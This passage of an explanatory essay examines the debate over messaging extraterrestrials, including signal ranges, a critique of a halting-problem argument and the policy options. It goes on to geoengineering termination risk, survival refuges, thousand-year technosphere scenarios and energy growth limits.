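where P is the transmitter's power, G is the gain (how tightly the antenna focuses its beam), B is the bandwidth and ν is the frequency. Bandwidth matters a great deal, because a signal spread over many frequencies has to compete with more noise. The ranges below assume that the listeners have an array of antennas with a total area of one square kilometre.

| Transmission | Power (watts) | Bandwidth (hertz) | Range (light-years) |
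|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo radar, narrow signal | 800,000 | 0.1 | 200,000 |
| Evpatoria dish, narrow signal | 100,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 300,000 | 1 | 50 |
| Arecibo radar, broadband signal | 800,000 | 20 million | 4.5 |
| Lone Signal message | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.5 |
| All mobile phones and television, broadband | 100 million | About 1 billion | 0.03 |

Lone Signal, a company that sent the public's messages into space, paid for the study and asked the researchers to include its transmitter. They calculated that its message would fade out before reaching the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away.

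Newer estimates of the radars' detection range are lower, but still far greater than those for other transmissions. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) estimates that today's best instruments could detect Earth's planetary radar from 12,000 light-years away, the transmitters NASA uses to talk to its spacecraft from 65, and mobile phone networks from 4. No radar signal has come close to travelling 12,000 light-years, because people have been transmitting for only about a century.

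Opponents of METI agree that past messages were faint. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, analysed Cosmic Call, a message that the radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev sent in 1999 from the 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. The target stars were 32 to 70 light-years away, but an identical dish could read the message from no more than 3 light-years away. Averaging the signal over four hours would let the dish detect it from 108 light-years away, but would erase the content. METI International's 2017 transmission was also too weak for anyone to hear, according to Centauri Dreams' *Whispering At The Stars* (2017).

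Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the decision in the form of an equation:

value of METI = p × M × Λ + side benefits − costs.

Here p is the probability that ETI detect the message, and M is the average value of their response, which is negative if harm outweighs benefit. Side benefits include public education. The factor Λ is 1 if civilizations last long enough to communicate and 0 if they do not. The paper sets this threshold at the time light takes to reach the nearest civilization, but a reply needs twice that. If civilizations last 10,000 years and the nearest is 2,500 light-years away, as Frank Drake once estimated, there is time for a reply. Drake and others estimated in 1961 that the nearest is about 15,000 light-years away, in which case any reply would come too late.

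The authors did not estimate p or M. They still concluded that faint messages should continue, because Earth's other emissions drown them out and they add almost nothing to p. That conclusion suited the sponsor, but it follows from the physics. They also assumed that radio is worth more to humanity than any risk from leakage, so nobody should switch it off. They reached no conclusion about powerful, long-lasting messages, because the answer depends on M.

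### The halting problem

Haqq-Misra tried to prove that nobody can work out whether messaging extraterrestrials would benefit or harm humanity before detecting them. He based the proof on the halting problem, a result in computer science, in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018, published in *Futures* in 2019).

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly.

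Haqq-Misra's proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a machine, T, can settle whether contact would be good or bad from a set of observations. It starts in the state "unknown" and moves to "benefit" or "harm" if the observations are sufficient.
2. Build another machine, T′, that halts if and only if T reaches "benefit" or "harm".
3. Whether T settles the question is now the same as whether T′ halts.
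4. The halting problem is undecidable, so the question about contact is undecidable too.

Step 4 does not follow, because the reduction runs in the wrong direction. To prove a problem undecidable, one must show that solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra would need a way to turn any program into a question about ETI whose answer reveals whether the program halts. Instead, he turned the question about ETI into a question about halting. At most, this shows that his problem is no harder than the halting problem.

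The same steps would "prove" that nobody can decide whether 7 is prime. Suppose a machine runs a program that tests for primes, and halts when the program returns a result. Whether the program returns a result for 7 is now a question about halting, yet it returns one immediately. The halting problem has no general solution, but many individual cases are easy.

Undecidability is also the wrong concept here, because it applies to infinite families of questions and "Would contact benefit humanity?" is a single question. If it has a yes-or-no answer, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. People do not know which because they lack evidence about ETI, not because of Turing's theorem.

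Haqq-Misra tells readers who find his conclusion obvious to skip the proof, and the conclusion can be defended without it. The astronomer Alan Penny had already argued in 2012 that nobody can know whether contact would be good or bad until someone detects ETI. This is plausible if it means that nobody can be certain. But Haqq-Misra goes further and says that a moratorium on METI cannot be justified as a pause for research, because no research could resolve the question.

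A pause can be worthwhile even if it only improves the odds of avoiding harm. For example, research might show that interstellar travel is prohibitively expensive, which would make an attack less likely without ruling out every kind of harm. Partial progress of this sort is possible even on an undecidable problem. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general test can determine whether an arbitrary AI system meets a standard of alignment, but that engineers can build particular systems that provably do.

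### Three policies

Haqq-Misra reasoned that because M is unknown, any policy has to assume a value for it. He described two existing positions and added a third, preliminary neutrality.

| Policy | Assumed value of contact | Should people send messages? | Earth's future visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary malevolence | Negative | No, at least until SETI succeeds | Lower |
| Assumed benevolence | Zero or positive | Yes, if the benefits justify the cost | Higher |
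| Preliminary neutrality | Zero | Yes, if someone wants to pay, until SETI or METI succeeds | About the same |

Under preliminary neutrality, all METI would stop after the first detection of ETI so that the world could discuss what to do. This pause would work if the detection came through SETI, but it would be too late if the detection were a reply to METI, because the ETI would already have received the message and decided how to respond.

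Setting M to zero is not neutral either, because an even chance of a great benefit or an equally great disaster also averages to zero, and many people would refuse that gamble. Haqq-Misra supports his policy by citing the lack of any reply to the few messages that could have received one by now, but this is weak evidence if those messages were as faint as the calculations suggest.

### Should anyone transmit?

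One can oppose METI without thinking hostile ETI likely, because a powerful message cannot be called back and exposes everyone to a risk that only the senders have accepted. Billingham and Benford want a moratorium until there is international agreement. They point out that hardly anyone objects to consulting the world before replying to a signal, and argue that consultation matters even more before a first message, when the senders know nothing about who might receive it. Gertz, in *Reviewing METI*, compares such messages with medical experiments, which have to pass an ethics review. The Space Review reported on a similar statement, signed by Elon Musk and the science fiction author David Brin among others, that called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sends a message.

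Listening is also a better use of money than transmitting, according to Billingham and Benford. They estimated that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light-years would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it transmitted continuously. A large radio telescope array costing about $2 billion could search the whole galaxy for extraterrestrial beacons.

Supporters answer that SETI depends on somebody transmitting. If every civilization decides it is safer only to listen, none will hear anything. Douglas Vakoch, the head of METI International, thinks that ETI may be waiting for younger civilizations to make the first move, and *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) quotes his view that METI is a way to test this. Supporters also say that leaked signals have already revealed Earth, so silence offers little protection. A moratorium might also last forever and deprive humanity of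 knowledge that could help it survive. Zaitsev suggested that civilizations that never try to make contact may die of isolation.

Two of these arguments are in tension. If ETI already know about Earth and are waiting for a greeting, then sending one would change their behavior, possibly for the worse. A greeting that changed nothing would be safe but pointless. Supporters therefore need a further reason to expect a friendly response. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) similarly observes that attitudes to METI generally reflect what people already believe about the effects of contact.

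Planetary radar is far more detectable than most messages, so opponents of sending messages have to explain why they tolerate it. They can reasonably answer that radar helps track dangerous asteroids, and that its beam does not stay on one star for years, as the beam of a serious message would.

The opponents' best argument is that a single group can decide for everyone. Suppose that 20 groups are able to send a powerful message, that sending one would be a mistake, and that each group independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. As in Hart's argument, one exception is enough, and the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This supports consultation before powerful transmissions, though not a ban on faint ones. The senders would also choose what to say on everyone's behalf, and *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022) points out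 that they would at first have a monopoly on communication with ETI.

No such consultation is compulsory. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports that no policy limits METI, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues thought a complete ban would be impossible to enforce. The existing rules concern what happens after a discovery. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, replaces a 2010 version. Under its seventh principle, SETI researchers should cooperate with international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply to a confirmed detection and what to say, and nobody should reply until the consultations are over. The declaration leaves the procedure to a separate agreement.

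The declaration guides people who take part in SETI, and others may not share its commitments. In *Beyond The Beacon* (2026), Michael Garrett warns that large corporations now have the computing power and AI to pursue a signal on their own, with no obligation to disclose what they find. The declaration also excludes METI before a detection, which a footnote calls a "separate and distinct subject". Researchers who follow the declaration should wait for the world's opinion before answering ETI, but this does not apply to messages sent before any detection.

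## Catastrophes, refuges and thousand-year futures, 2013 to 2025

While the dispute over METI continued, Baum and Haqq-Misra also studied catastrophes that begin on Earth. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013), which Baum led, considers a society that cools the planet artificially and then collapses. The society uses stratospheric aerosol injection, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back to space. This method might cost as little as a few billion dollars a year and could be running within about ten years.

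The particles fall out of the air within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the injections stop, the planet warms to the temperature it would have reached without them. In simulations, this warming is about 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate when the paper was published. It is even faster if people keep emitting carbon dioxide while the injections continue.

### When the cooling stops

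The scenario has four steps:

1. Emissions stay high, and countries use aerosols to hold the temperature steady.
2. A pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster destroys their ability to continue.
3. The particles fall out, and the planet warms rapidly.
4. Survivors who have already lost trade, fuel and fertilizer now lose harvests as well.

Step 2 requires an enormous disaster if many countries can do the spraying. Baum and colleagues think that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have been enough, because both left major industrial countries still functioning. A small country or a rich individual acting alone might stop for much smaller reasons, but others could then take over.

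In step 4, survivors could farm by hand, as people did for most of history. But a few days of extreme heat at the wrong time can ruin a crop, and the best crop for a region might change every few years. Farmers would have no climate scientists to tell them what to plant, and might not have the right seed. Baum and colleagues could not rule out either human extinction or the possibility that survivors would adapt and build a stronger civilization.

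They judge aerosol cooling by whether it lowers the chance of permanently destroying advanced civilization. Suppose that successful cooling removes the climate risk entirely, and that only a catastrophe would make people stop. Their equation then reduces to

risk avoided = (1 − c) × q − c × (d − s).

Here c is the chance of a catastrophe large enough to stop the injections, and q is the chance that climate change alone destroys civilization for good. If the catastrophe happens, the chance of permanent destruction is d with aerosol cooling and s without it. For example, if q is 0.1%, d is 15% and s is 10%, cooling raises the total risk by about 0.16 percentage points when c is 5% and lowers it by about 0.05 points when c is 1%. The risk is the same with or without cooling when c is about 2%.

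Nobody knows c to that precision. As an example of the kind of estimate they need, Baum and colleagues cite a 1% annual chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. At that rate, the chance of a war during 50 years of cooling is about 40%, although not every such war would end the injections. Parker and Peter Irvine (2018) argued that a sudden end to the cooling is much less likely than people had assumed. Baum and colleagues already accepted that nobody would want to stop the injections, so the disagreement is mainly about how well the system would survive a disaster.

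They also admitted leaving out two effects, either of which could reverse the result. Cooling might make a collapse less likely by keeping society strong, and fear of a sudden stop might push countries to cut emissions.

Their most controversial suggestion is that people today should perhaps refuse even to research aerosol cooling, so that later generations are not tempted to use it. This fits badly with their advice to spread the ability to inject aerosols across many countries so that some could continue if others collapsed, because that would take research. Their advice to cut emissions is easier to accept, since lower emissions reduce both the need for cooling and the warming that would follow if it stopped.

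### Where a few people could survive

The 2013 paper also recommended self-sufficient communities that could live through a collapse. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) described what such refuges would need. A refuge should be isolated from the catastrophe and able to feed itself. It should hold enough people to repopulate the world, along with seeds, tools and libraries. A catastrophe may come without warning, so people should live in the refuge all the time, and it has to be pleasant enough that they want to stay. The inhabitants need to monitor the outside world to know when to leave.

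Some of these requirements conflict. A refuge should be secret, so that desperate outsiders do not overrun it, but accessible, so that people can reach it in time.

Baum and colleagues treat "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, as the gold standard for a refuge. They compare underground, underwater and space sites that could achieve it. Each needs its own food. Stockpiles take up room and eventually run out. Growing plants also freshens the air, but may require some contact with the surface. Making food chemically uses less energy than growing it, though the meals may be less pleasant. Underground refuges also have to get rid of waste heat, for instance by piping it into groundwater or building inside a glacier.

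Space refuges offer exceptional isolation but can be very expensive. Baum and colleagues suggest adding them to missions that governments or companies would fund anyway for scientific, political or commercial reasons, which they think could make the refuges much more cost-effective. But a refuge has to keep working after deliveries from Earth stop. This self-sufficiency may be the most expensive part of a refuge, and the sponsors of an ordinary mission, such as a research base on the Moon, have little reason to pay for it because they can send food and spare parts.

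In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) was more sceptical about refuges in general. Some catastrophes would leave so many survivors elsewhere that a refuge would hardly matter, and others would kill the people inside it too. Submarine crews, people in existing shelters and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. Beckstead thought the most promising benefits of a refuge were its isolation and ability to keep a group working together.

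Cheaper refuges may be good enough for some disasters. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, note that islands are only partly surface-independent, because ships and aircraft can reach them. But a very remote island with underground or underwater shelters could protect people better than a mainland bunker in certain catastrophes. Baum later studied refuges that were not surface-independent. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022), he and Vanessa Adams found that China and Western Australia had both been successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. However, both could still trade with the rest of the world, which would not be possible in a pandemic that destroyed civilization elsewhere.

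Haqq-Misra's book *Sovereign Mars* (2022) gives a different reason for living in space. He argues that Mars should be a sovereign planet from the start, not controlled by governments or companies on Earth. Settlers could then develop their own values and institutions, and people on Earth might learn from them. An independent settlement would have to support itself, which would also make it a better refuge. But sponsors on Earth would have less reason to pay for a settlement they could not control.

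### Ten futures for Earth

The papers on catastrophe follow one chain of events at a time. In their study of Earth's technosphere, a 2024 preprint that a journal published in 2025, Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried to map a much wider range of futures, a thousand years ahead. They wanted examples to guide the search for technosignatures, which are traces of technology that astronomers could detect from a distance. The method has four stages:

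1. **Describe society.** The economy has scarce or plentiful resources. One actor, a few, everyone or nobody rules the world. Society is hierarchical or egalitarian. This gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations.
2. **Describe technology.** Five factors cover its overlap with the living world, its spread through space, whether anyone plans it, whether machines act without humans, and its smallest working scale. These give 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 360 combinations, and 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible futures.
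3. **Remove contradictions.** The authors scored each pair of features from 0 to 3 for consistency. For example, they ruled out a single world ruler in an egalitarian society. They rejected 8 of the 20 social pairs and 50 of the 113 technological ones, which left 3 societies and 11 technologies.
4. **Match and merge.** They kept 16 of the 33 remaining combinations, those in which society and technology seemed to share the same underlying story. Merging similar technologies reduced these to ten.

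Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, drafted arguments for and against the consistency of each pair and wrote a description of 300 to 500 words for each final scenario. The authors made the decisions, correcting some mistaken assessments, choosing which technologies to merge and giving each future a guiding myth. They then added populations and land use, and worked out how people in each world would meet needs such as food, protection and freedom.

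| Scenario | The world in a thousand years | Growth | Energy use (joules a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Big Brother is Watching | One ruler rations scarce resources | 0.12% a year | 2 × 10²¹ |
| S2 Wild West | Rivals compete for scarce resources | 0.26% a year | 8 × 10²¹ |
| S3 Golden Age | Plenty for all, with power widely shared | Stable | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| S4 Living with the Land | People live by simple tools and crafts | Stable after a collapse | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
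| S5 Transhumanism | Engineers have remade nature and Mars | Stable | 3 × 10²¹ |
| S6 Sword of Damocles | Fragile machinery keeps nature running | 0.35% a year | 2 × 10²² |
| S7 Restoration | Local technology helps nature recover | Stable after a collapse | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| S8 Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule between collapses | Oscillating | 2 × 10²¹ |
| S9 Deus Ex Machina | AI occupies the solar system | 0.98% a year | 10²⁵ |
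| S10 Out of Eden | Technology's opponents keep Earth, its supporters live in space | Stable | 2 × 10²¹ |

Three of the futures are stable, two are stable after a collapse, one oscillates and four grow. Only S9 grows fast enough to suggest expansion to other stars.

In S8, oligarchs take power after an AI catastrophe and extract as much as they can from Earth before the next collapse. Their spacecraft are about as capable as those of the Apollo programme. They build private bunkers underground and on the Moon, while everyone else hopes technology will provide stability. A third collapse is approaching. The 2013 paper warned that people in bunkers may lack the practical skills to survive once their supplies run out, and in S8 people are already losing knowledge of how whole systems work.

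In scenario S9, sentient AI leaves Earth, transforms Mars and Venus, and builds huge structures across the solar system. Humans keep an unspoiled planet and a few machines that provide everything they need. The combined population is 200 trillion. Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that AI drives the only rapid growth in their set of scenarios.

Three of the scenarios, S1, S2 and S6, also carry the danger described in 2013, because their people have raised carbon dioxide so far that they rely on aerosols to control the temperature. In a later paper, Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate greenhouse warming in °C as 5.35 × ln(CO₂/280), with carbon dioxide in parts per million. S6 has 30,000 parts per million, which implies 25 °C of warming, but aerosols hold it to 12 °C. If the injections stopped, the planet would warm by another 13 °C. In the same case, S1 would warm by about 8 °C and S2 by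 about 1 °C. The formula is only approximate at such high concentrations. Haqq-Misra and colleagues expect S1's government to fall, so that world could suffer the double catastrophe that Baum and colleagues described.

### What the scenarios leave out

For anyone interested in human survival, the main weakness is that all ten scenarios assume humans have not died out. The authors conclude that civilization is "not necessarily destined for collapse or extinction", but the scenarios cannot support the claim about extinction because the authors excluded it from the start. They also give no probabilities and warn against treating the share of scenarios with some feature as its likelihood, so three stable futures out of ten do not mean a 30% chance of stability.

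The consistency checks also depend heavily on the authors' judgement. They removed every future in which nobody rules the world, although a catastrophe could obviously cause global politics to break down. Yet they kept S9, in which an AI civilization travels faster than light, which is impossible under physics as currently understood. The authors acknowledge that other people using the same method might imagine different worlds.

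The slow growth in most scenarios also results largely from the study's assumptions. Haqq-Misra and colleagues chose each scenario's population, then calculated energy use by multiplying it by 75 billion joules per person per year, about the world average today. People who terraform planets would probably use far more energy than that, so the figures are a weak test of the Sustainability Solution.

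The scenarios also do not explain why the galaxy is silent. If even a small share of civilizations resembled S9 and kept expanding, Hart's objection would apply. An AI that replaced or left behind its makers would itself be a form of ETI.

### How much energy could a civilization use?

The scenarios do separate two things that the Kardashev scale usually joins, a civilization's energy use and its size. S9 and S10 both extend to the edge of the solar system, but S9 uses 5,000 times as much energy. In *Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2025), Haqq-Misra and colleagues, including the philosopher Clément Vidal, proposed a "luminosity limit" on the starlight that a civilization of a given size could harvest:

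E ≈ R^1.5 × 10^13.4 joules a year,

where R is the radius in metres of the region from which it can obtain resources. For S9, R is 2 × 10¹³ metres, so R^1.5 is about 9 × 10¹⁹. Multiplying by 10^13.4, or 2.5 × 10¹³, gives a limit of about 2 × 10³³ joules a year. S9 uses 10²⁵, about one part in 200 million. All ten scenarios fall below the limit.

The paper calls this a hard limit for any civilization that runs on starlight, but the formula comes from a line drawn between two points on an extended Kardashev scale, a planet and the whole observable universe, and it fails between them. For a region reaching out to Jupiter's orbit, the formula allows about 2 × 10³¹ joules a year. Dyson's shell, built from Jupiter's material, could collect the Sun's entire output of about 10³⁴ joules a year, hundreds of times more. The formula is useful for comparing scenarios but does not set a physical limit.

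Vidal has also suggested that a civilization could exceed the limit by consuming the matter of stars. Some pairs of stars in which one draws gas from the other might be such "stellivores". This is highly speculative, since ordinary astrophysics explains why gas flows between close stars.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, return to the older habit of projecting growth until it meets a physical barrier. They report that AI's electricity demand has grown by 15% a year over the last five years. AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and they expect it to equal all other uses by about 2050. (If other demand keeps growing at its present 3% a year, the date is closer to 2060.) Starting from the world's total energy use today, their formulas give the following times:

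| Limit | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 302 | 60 |
| Waste heat warms Earth's surface to 100 °C | 310 | 62 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 681 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 1,019 | 204 |

Heat becomes fatal long before the fuel runs out, as von Hoerner had warned. At 15% growth, humanity would reach the energy use of scenario S9 in about 65 years instead of a thousand.

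The 15% column applies AI's growth rate to all energy use from the first year. Starting from AI's small share would delay the first limit by about 40 years. The bigger problem is assuming that a growth rate observed for five years will last for decades or centuries. Von Hoerner made the same assumption about 7% growth, which did not last. Haqq-Misra and colleagues instead hold energy use per person at today's level for a thousand years. They also suggest that AI could become so efficient that further progress no longer needs ever more energy. Nachtrieb and Smith show that growth at the current AI rate must slow within about a lifetime if the energy use is to stay on Earth, though neither approach is a forecast.

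### What telescopes could detect

In *Strategies for Observing Technosignatures on Terrestrial Exoplanets*, accepted in November 2025, Haqq-Misra and colleagues asked whether astronomers could recognize the ten futures around other stars. They began with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA hopes to launch in the 2040s. It should be able to photograph at least 25 potentially habitable planets and analyse the light they reflect. In up to eight of the ten scenarios, it could find raised levels of both carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which burning fuel produces.

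Other instruments could then look for more specific evidence. Radio telescopes could pick up deliberate transmissions in two scenarios. The Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, a proposed infrared observatory, could detect carbon dioxide together with industrial chlorofluorocarbons in four scenarios. In two of those four, it could also detect the gases that large-scale farming releases.

The most powerful civilization would be among the hardest to recognize. In S9 and S10, Earth's atmosphere is the same as it was before agriculture, so an astronomer would see a living planet with no sign of industry. A telescope that used the Sun's gravity as a lens could reveal large structures on planetary surfaces in two scenarios that would otherwise show nothing, but sending a probe would be the most conclusive method.

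Even a clear detection might reveal little about how long civilizations last. S1 is heading for collapse and S3 could continue indefinitely, but both have more carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide than Earth has today. Astronomers would need much more than atmospheric data to tell a lasting civilization from a failing one.
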